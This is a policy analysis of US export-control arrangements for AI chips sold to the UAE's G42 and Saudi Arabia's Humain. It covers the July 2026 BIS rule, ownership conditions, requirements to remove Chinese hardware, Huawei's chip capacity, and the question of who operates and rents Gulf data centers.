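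BIS warned that approval does not override part 744 of the export regulations, which includes the Entity List and requires licences for certain end uses and end users whatever the destination. Exporters must also avoid transactions that they know will break the rules. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that knowledge here includes "an awareness of a high probability". If Nvidia had strong evidence that G42 was passing chips to a Chinese military supplier, it could not rely on G42's approval to ship more.

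These limits mostly concern who receives the hardware and for what purpose. The rule doesn't ban Chinese equipment near the chips, and it sets no terms for remote customers or for storing model weights. Companies may still follow such terms under a contract or by choice, but their approval under the rule doesn't depend on doing so.

Squire Patton Boggs objected to press reports that the rule had made chips and military goods licence-free for the UAE. The firm stressed that most licensing requirements remain and that recipients must be approved by name. The correction is important for most Emirati companies, but for G42 the reports were close to the truth about chips.

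Other companies can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS will consider US security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's compliance record. The notice gives the Defense Department no role in these decisions.

The change of status also has effects outside export control. Morgan Lewis noted that STA eligibility could spare the UAE government some mandatory filings when it invests in American companies with critical technology. G42 and Core42 don't get this benefit because BIS left them out of STA. Anyone who changes a country's general status to settle a dispute about chips should check what else depends on it.

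### Turning G42 into a US company

The approval for G42 and Core42 ends on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. In its introduction to the rule, BIS links this date to ownership, saying the two companies will have to apply to stay on the list if they have not "become U.S. companies" by then.

Nobody has defined the phrase in public. As Morgan Lewis observed, the rule does not explain what becoming a US company means. The possible meanings differ a great deal:

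- G42 could register a new parent company in the United States. This would be cheap and might leave the same people in charge.
- It could move its headquarters and senior managers, which would bring more of its decisions within reach of American courts.
- It could sell most of its shares to Americans. Just Security cited reports that Emirati officials had promised a company "mostly owned by U.S. investors".
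- It could give American directors control of the board. This would affect daily decisions most, but a company can have mostly American shareholders without it.

G42 has not publicly chosen among them. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Another option was to create a new entity in the United States. The executives had made no final decision, and G42 declined to discuss confidential talks. No buyer is publicly known, with four months left before the deadline.

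Two American firms, Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, already own stakes in G42. So do the UAE's ruling family and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. A sale would therefore have to reduce Emirati ownership of a company that the UAE's national security adviser chairs, and both governments might find that awkward.

The eight American companies' places on the list have no expiry date, but BIS can amend the list and remove any of them. TNW therefore overstated the case when it argued that American ownership would turn a licence into "a property right". An American owner would make G42 easier to investigate and punish, but the owner would also profit when G42 found new customers, and so might have the same mixed motives that Microsoft has in auditing G42.

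The deadline is also less strict than it appears, because G42 could miss it, apply to stay on the list and receive an answer within 30 days. For the condition to have much effect, BIS would have to publish a test covering ownership, voting power and board control, and then refuse an application that failed it.

### What the United States got in return

Andrew Leber, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy made the main case against the rule in Just Security. They argued that the administration had given up control over computing power, perhaps one of its most valuable geopolitical assets, for little in return. The UAE appeared to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. G42 could now buy possibly millions of chips without the conditions placed on earlier shipments.

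They also thought the US government would have less visibility and less legal authority if somebody tried to steal model weights. On their reading, the earlier licences no longer apply, so the conditions on chips G42 already holds may have lapsed too.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) explains the decision by citing the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its support for Operation Epic Fury in the war with Iran, and its commitment to preventing diversion and misuse of US technology. The UAE had also reaffirmed its promise of matching investment in American AI infrastructure. In the Federal Register notice, BIS added that it keeps an export control officer in the UAE and works closely with local authorities.

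The UAE sees the rule as recognition of what it has already done. Its embassy describes the AI partnership as a "gold standard" for access to American technology and lists earlier commitments, including the Microsoft–G42 agreement, a declaration on secure supply chains that the UAE signed in January 2026, and a monitoring system that G42 is testing. The ambassador says that the UAE is "not hedging" between the United States and other suppliers. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, went further and argued that the new status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). He also called some of the commentary inaccurate.

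BIS and the UAE point mainly to past conduct and the wider alliance, while the critics ask what new duties the UAE accepted in July. The critics have the stronger argument on that narrower question. The investment promise dates from 2025, the UAE had already given its support in the war, and Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who praised G42's monitoring system, described that system as voluntary. The plan to make G42 a US company is the main new commitment, but its content is unclear.

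The rule may still have been justified. A government may reasonably reward an ally in wartime, and licensing works poorly if officials delay licences for reasons unrelated to security. The UAE had grown frustrated with the delays. But BIS could have removed the delays and kept the conditions. Each company's entry on the approved list already states what the company may receive, so BIS could have added a few lines to G42's entry covering remote customers, Chinese equipment and reporting, and made the exemption depend on them.

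### The dispute over World Liberty Financial

Critics of the deals also point to money that passed between Emirati officials and the president's family. The Senate Banking Committee Democrats' report *American National Security for Sale* sets out the allegations and relies heavily on press investigations.

Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoun agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for $500 million. Trump family companies reportedly received at least $187 million up front. The family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy and a co-founder of the business, reportedly received at least $31 million. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel later joined World Liberty's board.

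In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX would invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using World Liberty's digital currency. The Democrats list ten later decisions by the administration that benefited the UAE, including the preliminary agreement on 500,000 chips and G42's November licence. They write that the decisions "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme.

Helberg rejected the suggestion at a congressional hearing in February 2026. Helberg said it wrongly assumed that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, because the United States wants to export AI chips. TNW noted that no investigation has found improper conduct.

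The order of events is suspicious but doesn't prove that one caused the other. Some of the ten decisions are weak evidence. Abandoning the diffusion rule helped many countries, and Humain received the same number of chips as G42 on the same day, although the Democrats allege no similar payment from Saudi Arabia. The July rule came after their report and benefited only the UAE, so it may look more like a favour. But the war with Iran could also explain it, and Just Security suggested that both might have played a part.

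Even if the payments bought no favours, they make the security terms less credible. A company that fails an audit may believe its owner can settle the matter with the president. A later administration may also reopen terms it suspects its predecessor sold. Drafters can reduce both risks by requiring officials to disclose financial ties with the recipient and barring anyone with such ties from licensing decisions.

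### Who can change the terms

The instruments differ in how easily each side can alter them, and in how much an outsider would notice.

| Instrument | Who can change it | How fast | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 contract | The two companies | As soon as both agree | Summaries and press reports |
| Agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia | The governments together, though either could stop cooperating | No public procedure | Announcements without the detailed commitments |
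| Export licences | BIS | By notice to the licence holder | Sometimes the buyer and the quantity, rarely the conditions |
| BIS enforcement guidance | BIS | On the day of publication | The full text |
| Export rules | BIS | On the day BIS chooses | The full text, including the approved entities |
| Legislation | Congress and the president | Usually months or years | The full text and most of the debate |

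BIS issued the July rule without the usual public notice and comment period, which export control law does not require for such rules. The rule took effect on 10 July 2026, the day BIS released it and four days before it appeared in the printed Federal Register. BIS could reverse it just as quickly, although doing so would damage relations with a wartime partner.

Publishing a rule also does not make it last. The Trump administration abandoned the diffusion rule about four months after it was published. The rule would have let companies exceed national caps on chips in exchange for security commitments, and every buyer could have seen those terms. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the rule.

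A country's position can depend as much on BIS's guidance as on the regulations it interprets. As written, the regulations require a licence for a French company to get Nvidia's best chips, but the guidance shows that BIS doesn't enforce that requirement in France.

A licence is the most flexible of these instruments because BIS can adjust the conditions for each shipment. Licences are also confidential, so they can include sensitive details of a building's defences, but BIS could relax a condition without outsiders noticing. A better design would put the main duties in a public rule and the technical details in licences. If the supplier doubts the recipient's intentions, it should approve chips in small batches, so that each new batch depends on how the recipient treated the last.

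Congress could make some terms harder to reverse. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that in November 2026 members were trying to add several chip control bills to the annual defence policy act. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and John Moolenaar, the Republican who had questioned the Microsoft deal, both pressed for legislation, and the departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had given them new arguments. A statute would bind later administrations, but Congress would be slow to update it when chips or methods of evasion changed.

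### Saudi Arabia in December 2026

Saudi Arabia has an agreement with the United States but no equivalent of the UAE's July rule. Humain still needs licences for advanced chips, and the chips it received under the November 2025 approval are still subject to that approval's security and reporting requirements. No Saudi ministry or company has a general exemption like G42's.

In October 2026, Humain announced plans with Nvidia to install around 27,000 chips and develop up to 84 megawatts of capacity, starting in the last quarter of the year. The chip count and capacity are consistent, since they imply about 3.1 kilowatts per chip, close to Just Security's estimate for Blackwell data centers. The 27,000 chips would also fit within the 35,000 that the Commerce Department approved, if enough of that allowance remains.

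Humain's larger projects would need more chips than its approval allows. Humain and Elon Musk's company xAI plan a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia, which at Just Security's ratio would hold about 175,000 chips, five times the number Humain is approved for. xAI might obtain its own licences, but its place on the UAE list doesn't help it in Saudi Arabia. Humain also expects large installations with Nvidia from mid-2027.

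Saudi Arabia will probably ask for the UAE's terms, as Just Security predicted. Morgan Lewis expects the July rule to serve as a template for other Gulf states. Saudi Arabia can easily argue for equal treatment, since both countries received the same number of chips in 2025 under similarly worded conditions. For now, BIS has to approve Humain's purchases, so it can set security terms for Saudi Arabia that it no longer sets for G42.

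## Requiring the partner to remove Chinese hardware

The Biden administration held up Microsoft's investment in G42 until G42 made several concessions, including agreeing to remove Huawei equipment from its networks, according to *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. Humain later made a similar promise in order to get its own chips.

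"Chinese hardware" could mean the servers in one building or every camera and phone mast in the country. The right definition depends on what the supplier wants the condition to achieve.

### What the condition is for

US officials allege that Huawei's equipment exposes its users to Chinese espionage, which Huawei denies. Manufacturers usually write the software updates for their switches and servers, and often send engineers to repair them, so they have regular opportunities to copy data. This risk extends beyond data centers. Defense One's *How China's tech giants wired the Gulf* (2025) points out that Huawei supplied the 5G networks near Al Dhafra Air Base, outside Abu Dhabi. Lim reported that White House adviser Tarun Chhabra wanted "trusted digital infrastructure" wherever the United States has a strong military or economic presence.

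Preventing American technology from leaking to China is a different problem that mostly concerns people and companies. An engineer could send software to a Chinese partner from a building that contains no Chinese equipment.

The United States also wants to take customers away from Huawei. Microsoft officials told CSIS that chip exports could "lock" the UAE into American technology, because moving between cloud systems is expensive. CSIS was sceptical, since a company with enough engineers can switch. G42 was already buying from several American chip designers, and Core42 wanted its software to hide chip differences from customers. If switching is that easy, scrapping old Huawei servers does little to keep G42 from buying new ones, so the condition also has to cover future purchases.

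| Drafting choice | To prevent spying | To prevent leakage | To displace Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Anything that handles data, records images or takes remote commands | Mainly systems that Chinese engineers service | All new purchases in the sector |
| Bodies | The operator, its landlord and its network suppliers | Every company under the same control | The whole state |
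| Investments | Rarely relevant | Those that bring joint projects, board seats or technical information | All holdings in competing suppliers |
| Staff and research | Maintenance staff | Employees, advisers and research partners | Research that builds on Chinese systems |

### Which equipment, and whose

A list of banned brands is simple to write, but a partner can easily get around it. G42 invested in xFusion, a Chinese company that took over part of Huawei's server business in 2021. A ban that named only Huawei would not cover xFusion's servers.

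The place of manufacture is a poor test too. Lenovo, a Chinese company, expects to begin mass-producing a laptop in Riyadh by the end of 2026, according to Semafor's *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia* (2026). Under this test, that laptop would count as Saudi, and an American server with a Chinese-made part might count as Chinese. A better test would be where the manufacturer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, which BIS already uses for chip buyers.

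Drafters could then limit the ban to equipment that processes, stores or carries data, records images, or accepts commands over a network. This would cover cameras and cooling controls but exempt racks and ordinary cables, which are much less useful to a spy. Cameras deserve a specific mention because the UAE built its city surveillance programme with help from Huawei and two Chinese camera makers, Hikvision and Dahua. American data center companies can now get alternatives more easily. The July 2026 Federal Register notice explains that approved American companies can bring security equipment such as thermal cameras into the UAE under the STA exception.

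Deciding which organizations the requirement should cover is harder. In 2022 e&, the state telecoms company, launched a cloud product with Huawei months after launching a similar one with Microsoft. In October 2024 it signed a $1 billion cloud agreement with Amazon Web Services that relies partly on e&'s network. An American cloud company can therefore keep Huawei out of its own building and still depend on a carrier that works with Huawei.

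A ban across the whole state would solve this, but neither Gulf government is likely to accept one. An Emirati strategist told CSIS that complete decoupling from China was "anathema" to the country's policymakers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that economic ties with China limit how far Gulf states will align with Washington outside core security matters.

A more realistic boundary would include the AI data centers, the networks connecting them, and every company under the same control as the operator. It should also include any ministry that receives chips, because G42's promise about Huawei doesn't bind the government.

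Investments and joint research need their own clauses. A small shareholding in ByteDance gives G42 a financial interest in a Chinese company, but it doesn't by itself give ByteDance access to G42's systems. Joint research might give a Chinese partner that access, and *'We cannot work with both sides'* (Confino, 2023) reports that much of G42's work with Chinese companies was in AI research. US officials also worried about the past affiliations of G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, so a clause on staff should cover outside directorships and paid advisory work as well as employment.

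### What G42 removed and sold

By November 2023, Biden officials had been pressing G42 to cut its ties with Huawei, and the CIA had written a classified report on Xiao, according to the New York Times, as cited by Fortune (2023). In December, Xiao announced that G42 would phase out purchases of Huawei hardware, which included servers and other data center equipment. "We cannot work with both sides," he said. He also gave a commercial reason, saying that Chinese companies were "not leaders" in AI.

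As well as ending purchases, G42 removed Chinese hardware it already owned. One of its representatives told CSIS that it had scrapped $1.7 billion to $2 billion worth, but another admitted that much of this hardware had already lost a lot of its value, so scrapping it probably cost G42 less than those figures suggest. Microsoft officials said that their staff had visited G42's facilities and seen Huawei equipment being removed. Their account is the best public evidence of removal, but Microsoft needed the deal to succeed, and nobody has published an inventory.

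The evidence on shareholdings is weaker, and accounts conflict on when G42 sold them. A G42 representative told CSIS that the company had sold its stakes in ByteDance, xFusion and the phone maker Honor in November 2023. Confino reported in December that G42 still owned $100 million of ByteDance shares. G42's investment arm said in February 2024 that it had sold all its Chinese investments, but in July the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party was still describing a pledge to wind them down.

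Some of these accounts may have been out of date. The reported transfer of the shares to Lunate matters more, because Sheikh Tahnoun oversees that company too. CSIS concluded that the transfer looked more like a reorganisation than a true divestment, and that seems right.

CSIS gave two other reasons for doubt, both less persuasive. The first was that China had not complained publicly about the removal, although it had retaliated in similar cases, which might suggest a private understanding with the UAE. But Beijing may have stayed quiet to protect its other business there. The second was that Lunate advertised an index fund whose largest holdings included Alibaba and Xiaomi, but such a fund gives an investor almost no influence over those companies.

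### Allegations about G42 and the Chinese military

The House committee said in January 2024 that G42 had extensive ties to several Chinese firms involved in state surveillance and military research. Its chairman, Mike Gallagher, wrote to the Commerce Department that G42 maintained "active relationships with blacklisted entities", including Huawei. G42 categorically denied the allegations about its links to the Chinese government and military, according to the AFP report in Space War.

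In a statement quoted by EnterpriseAM, G42 called partnerships with some Chinese companies standard practice in the industry and said its strategy in advanced technologies since 2022 had been "not to engage with Chinese companies". That is hard to reconcile with Xiao's announcement, only weeks earlier, that G42 would phase out Huawei purchases. The strategy may have applied only to new projects, but G42 did not say so in the statement.

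A more serious allegation followed in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 technology had reached Huawei and helped China extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. The technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. It was unclear whether G42 knew that the Chinese military would use the technology, and the UAE may not have broken any law.

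FDD called the report unconfirmed but wanted a stronger intelligence review and urged the administration to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE. The Commerce Department approved chips for G42 less than a month later.

Even if the report is accurate, it doesn't show that G42 broke its promise about Huawei, because the intelligence dates from before the promise. A requirement to remove Chinese hardware also wouldn't prevent the kind of transfer it describes. G42 allegedly transferred software to Huawei, which it could have done from a data center full of American servers. Preventing such transfers would require a ban on sharing technology with Chinese companies, backed by checks on G42's research partners and exports.

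### What Humain has promised

Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said in October 2025 that the company had given US officials detailed guarantees, including one not to buy Huawei equipment. "I will never do that," he told Bloomberg (*Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech in Bid for US Chips*, Bloomberg Government, 2025). Humain had begun work only that year, so it was promising to keep Chinese equipment out of new data centers, which is easier than removing it from old ones.

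To obtain its chip licences, Humain also agreed not to let anyone train Chinese frontier models on its computers, according to Semafor. It can still run finished Chinese models and plans to offer open-source ones to its customers. It has commissioned an Arabic-language model from MiniMax, a Chinese developer.

These plans don't appear to break the promises, but they work against the aim of displacing Chinese suppliers. The spying risk is smaller than with Huawei equipment, because Humain can run a downloaded model on its own machines without connecting to the developer. Drafters who object to Chinese models would need a separate clause about software.

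The promises also leave out the Saudi organisations around Humain. In July 2025 the Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government body, was in advanced talks to buy Huawei AI chips, according to a source in the Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). No final deal had been reached by then. Humain's owner, the Public Investment Fund, also backs a company that works with Dahua. The fund's AI arm formed a $207 million joint venture with SenseTime, a Chinese computer-vision company.

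### Chinese clouds in both countries

Chinese cloud companies still operate in both states. In Saudi Arabia, Huawei opened a Riyadh cloud data center in September 2023, and Alibaba's joint venture with Saudi Telecom serves government ministries and banks. Alibaba also has a cloud region (a local group of data centers) in the UAE, according to TrendForce. Huawei was still present in the UAE in May 2025, according to *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

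Chinese tech companies have expanded in Saudi Arabia since Humain got its licence. In September 2026 Tencent Cloud got a licence to serve Saudi government and financial clients. ByteDance's cloud business, BytePlus, agreed to build its first physical cloud infrastructure in the Middle East with the Saudi telecoms operator Mobily, according to Semafor's *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia* (2026). American companies still dominate the Saudi market, and Amazon Web Services alone is building $5.3 billion of data centers there.

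According to Defense One, Chinese suppliers are popular because they keep sensitive data inside the customer's country and often absorb much of the start-up cost. They also don't ask for political reforms. An American supplier that wants a ministry to give up a Chinese cloud will have to compete on those points too.

### Telling removal from relabelling or transfer

A reviewer who visits after the hardware has been replaced will see American servers but will not know where the old equipment went. The partner should therefore supply an inventory with serial numbers before it removes anything. The reviewer can compare this list with old invoices and Huawei's support contracts, which may reveal machines the partner left out.

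Several checks would then expose a false removal:

- Each serial number should lead to a record of destruction or sale. If the machine turns up at Khazna, e& or a ministry, the partner has only transferred it.
- The reviewer should open a sample of the new machines and examine their circuit boards and built-in software, because a new badge on the case can hide the original maker.
- Payments to Huawei for repairs, spare parts or software licences suggest that some of its equipment is still running.
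- The accounts should show both the value written off and the cost of replacements. They would also show whether G42's $1.7 billion to $2 billion was the original price or the remaining value.

For shareholdings, the reviewer should find out who controls the buyer, who votes the shares and whether the seller can buy them back. A sale should count only if the seller's owners do not control the buyer. The reported transfer to Lunate fails that test. The test would exclude many Emirati buyers, because Sheikh Tahnoun oversees several of the country's sovereign funds.

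BIS could ask for these records if G42 and Core42 have to apply to stay on the approved list in April 2027.

### Whether refusing chips would push the Gulf towards China

Supporters of the Gulf deals argue that the Gulf states will buy from Huawei if the United States refuses to sell them chips or demands too much in return. The argument depends on how many chips Huawei can spare.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so Huawei's total output amounts to less than 4% of Nvidia's computing power. On paper, one Nvidia B300 performs as many calculations as 6.75 of Huawei's Ascend 950s. Counting each GB300 in the Gulf licences as one B300, Huawei would need the following quantities to match the American offers:

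| American offer | Equivalent in Ascend 950s | Compared with Huawei's estimated 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000 chips, the 2025 limit for G42 or Humain alone | About 236,000 | 16% |
| 70,000 chips, the two limits together | About 473,000 | 32% |
| 500,000 chips, the UAE's annual figure in the May 2025 draft | About 3.4 million | 225% |

Huawei could match the 2025 licences only by diverting a large part of its output from Chinese customers. It already cannot fully meet demand in China and is limiting deliveries abroad, according to a September 2026 Reuters report relayed in Ukrainian by Компьютерное Обозрение's *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів*. The price of one version of the Ascend 950 has risen by about 20%, according to Tom's Hardware.

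The shortage is likely to get worse. *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reported in late November that new US rules will further restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips and overseas data centers. Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans, so they have more reason to buy whatever chips Huawei makes.

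Huawei wants foreign customers. It planned to show a large AI system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, in Barcelona and to start selling it in the last quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Huawei to Show Atlas 950 SuperPoD Overseas for First Time*. Each system uses 8,192 chips, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 chips of that type this year, enough for about 39 systems worldwide. Matching G42's 2025 licence alone would take about 29 of them.

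These comparisons count calculations, which matter most for training. Running a finished model often depends more on how quickly a chip can read its memory, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei may roughly match Nvidia per dollar on that measure. A Gulf government that only wanted a chatbot for its ministries might manage with a few thousand Huawei chips, and Beijing could supply them for political reasons. The buyer would still face a legal risk, because the US has warned in guidance that unapproved use of several Ascend chips may bring penalties.

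Huawei is unlikely to catch up soon. It has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei could keep producing only around 1% as much computing power as Nvidia through 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

The argument is stronger for technology other than chips. China can already supply the Gulf with cloud services, AI models, cameras and 5G equipment, and Huawei has offered remote access to its better chips in China. Emirati officials told CSIS that America's technological lead was the main reason they were willing to decouple from China in AI. Huawei was using slow American chip approvals to portray the United States as unreliable. American companies could therefore lose cloud and software customers after a flat refusal, even if Huawei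 had few chips to sell.

But a removal clause still lets a partner that complies get American chips. G42 and Humain both accepted limits on Huawei equipment to get them, and Huawei still can't supply replacements at the scale the two companies want. The United States could probably obtain a wider clause covering affiliates and network suppliers, provided it approved chips promptly once the partner complied.

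## Deciding who runs the data center and who may use it

A data center with no Chinese equipment can still do work for a Chinese company. To prevent that, the security terms have to specify who runs the data center and which customers the operator may accept, but the Gulf deals are vague about both.

### Four roles

A data center has a landowner, a chip owner, an operator and customers. One company can hold several of these roles, and each role brings different powers.

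| Role | What it can see | What it can copy | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Deliveries, visitors and electricity use | Nothing on the machines, unless its staff can reach them | Power, cooling and entry to the building |
| Chip owner | Whatever its contract with the operator lets it inspect | Nothing, unless it also has a login or physical access | Nothing directly, though it can end a lease and reclaim the chips |
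| Operator | Customers' accounts, payments, chip use and network traffic | Stored files and perhaps data in memory, unless encryption prevents it | Any customer's access, within minutes |
| Customer | Its own work | Its own data and results, including any model it trains | Its own jobs, and the accounts of anyone it resells to |

If a supplier can place a trusted company in only one role, it should make that company the operator. The operator knows who the customers are and can cut off one without disturbing the rest, whereas a landowner might have to cut power to a whole hall.

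The word "operator" needs defining because one company may handle cooling and repairs while another runs the cloud software, as in the Microsoft–G42 arrangement. For customer checks, the operator should mean whoever holds the administrator accounts, the logins that can assign chips and create other accounts.

Customers can resell their access. A small cloud company might rent a thousand chips in Abu Dhabi and rent them out to firms the operator has never heard of. The terms should require every customer to impose the same restrictions on anyone it resells to.

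### The Abu Dhabi campus and Stargate UAE

The U.S. Department of Commerce's May 2025 announcement gives two accounts of who will run the five-gigawatt campus. In the main text, G42 builds the campus and several US companies are partners in operating it. In his own statement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American companies will operate the data centers." A partnership could leave G42 with administrator accounts, which Lutnick's version seems to rule out.

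The announcement reserves the computing power for US hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and "approved cloud service providers". It doesn't name the providers or the body that approves them. The two governments also promised to improve checks on customers' identities.

A ban on remote use would defeat the purpose of the campus. American cloud companies are supposed to use it to serve the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE. Most users will therefore be outside the country, and the terms have to distinguish acceptable customers from unacceptable ones.

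The six partners in Stargate UAE, the first project on the campus, are G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). G42 is the builder and probably the chip owner, and OpenAI is the main customer. Epoch AI notes that Oracle may also buy some of the chips. The operator is less certain. An unsigned online list, *gigawatt site inventory*, includes OpenAI among the operators. This fits Lutnick's statement, but the list is weak evidence. The partners do not appear to have said publicly who will hold the administrator accounts.

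OpenAI would be a good choice to operate its own part of the site, because it has valuable models there and therefore a strong reason to keep unauthorized people off the machines. Emirati ministries could use those models without access to the chips. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the completed first phase could connect every UAE government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times. But having OpenAI in the first gigawatt would not protect the site's other four gigawatts.

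None of this had been tested in practice by late November 2026, when Epoch AI still listed no capacity in operation. Epoch AI inferred its December date for the first 200 megawatts from a similar data center in the emirate of Ajman. In November 2025, the two Stargate buildings looked three to six months behind the Ajman one but were going up faster. The Ajman building was running more than a year late. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt around January 2028. G42 told Reuters in September that work was progressing as planned.

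The plan to spread the later phases across the country complicates the terms. Officials are considering underground sites and may put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Terms that name only "the campus" might not cover these sites. An American operator would probably also find it harder to get full access to a bunker holding Emirati military data than to a commercial building.

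The requirement for an American operator may have weakened. In May 2025 the UAE's ambassador cited the direct involvement of leading US companies as a protection against unauthorised access (Al Otaiba, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). Since July 2026, G42 has been able to import chips as an approved entity, apparently without any American company operating them.

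### Humain's sites and their American customers

Humain expects to own its chips and operate its own data centers, so Americans would mainly be suppliers and customers. This appears to conflict with Lutnick's condition that only approved American operators could run the chips, reported in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. The Commerce Department still approved chips for Humain, but the conditions of that approval are unpublished and may require an American operator.

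Of the 84 megawatts that Humain announced with Nvidia in October, 50 are for a US customer that Humain has not named, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If the chips are spread evenly across the 84 megawatts, that customer would use about 16,000 of the planned 27,000. xAI, Humain's partner in a planned 500-megawatt data center, could become a much larger customer.

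An American customer is somewhat reassuring because the company using those chips would be subject to US law. But that company sees only its own work and cannot tell who is renting the other 34 megawatts. BIS could find out by requiring Humain to report every large customer in confidence, including the unnamed one.

| Site | Builder or landowner | Chip owner | Operator | Main customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
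| Microsoft's cloud in the UAE | G42 | Microsoft | G42 for the building, Microsoft for the cloud | Microsoft's cloud customers |
| Stargate UAE | G42 | Probably G42, perhaps also Oracle | American companies, probably including OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Humain's sites with Nvidia | Humain | Humain | Humain | An unnamed US company for 50 of 84 megawatts |

Humain will need many more customers if it builds what it plans. It aims for more than six gigawatts of capacity, over 70 times that of the October project, and wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) in the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية.

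Other Saudi companies also want to sell computing power abroad. DataVolt is building a $1 billion data center to do this at NEOM, the kingdom's new development on the Red Sea (Martin 2026, *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM*). Humain's promises about its customers don't bind DataVolt, so BIS would have to put similar terms in any licence for DataVolt's chips.

### How a barred company can rent chips

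Export controls on chips mostly apply when a chip crosses a border or changes hands, and a customer can use chips through the cloud without either happening. A Chinese developer could register a company in a third country, open an account with a Gulf data center and upload its training data. It could then rent several thousand chips for two months, download the finished model and close the account.

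In May 2025 the House committee on China warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "actively working to indirectly access our most advanced technology" (Combs, *UAE chip deal*). Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, has described the problem as China "renting what they can't buy" (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026).

Renting still leaves the supplier better off than selling. The operator can watch how a tenant uses the chips and stop the work partway through, which nobody can do with smuggled chips in Shenzhen. But this advantage depends on the operator identifying the tenant, and the tenant keeps any model it has already downloaded.

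### What the BIS guidance covers

BIS addressed renting in May 2025, in *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing*. It set out three activities that may need a licence when they help to train AI models for companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another D:5 country:

- Someone exports or transfers chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them for such training.
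- A cloud provider already has the chips, and someone transfers them to such a use. BIS counts a change of end use or end user as a transfer.
- An American person or company supports the training, for example by working on it under contract. If G42 becomes a US company, this rule could apply to G42 directly.

In all three cases, the licence requirement depends on knowledge that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A Chinese retailer that rents chips to train a shopping assistant would normally fall outside it. A company that only runs a finished model would normally fall outside it too, because the statement concerns training.

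Companies can't escape the rule by avoiding questions, since BIS forbids them to "self-blind". BIS can also put a foreign company on the Entity List for acting against US security interests, even if it has broken no rule. Being listed may be the more serious threat to a Gulf operator that needs a steady supply of new chips.

On the same day, BIS published advice for chip sellers, *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. It recommends that a cloud provider attest that it is not giving D:5 companies access to chips for training AI models. This is broader than the licence requirement because it covers civilian models, such as a shopping assistant, as well as weapons models. The attestation is only recommended, but a drafter could make it binding with very few changes.

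The advice also singles out data centers of 10 megawatts or more for extra scrutiny. At about 3.1 kilowatts per chip, the ratio in Humain's October plan, 10 megawatts would power roughly 3,200 chips. The first stage of Stargate UAE is 20 times that size, so the threshold does little to rank the Gulf projects, though it may help a seller who deals with hundreds of small data centers.

BIS's May 2026 guidance, *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, covers chip purchases. Quartz (2026) describes the concern behind it, that Chinese AI companies had obtained advanced chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia without the necessary licences. The guidance confirmed that chips for these subsidiaries need a licence anywhere outside the United States. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needs a licence to buy Blackwell chips,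 but the guidance doesn't specify whether it may rent them from another company in Malaysia.

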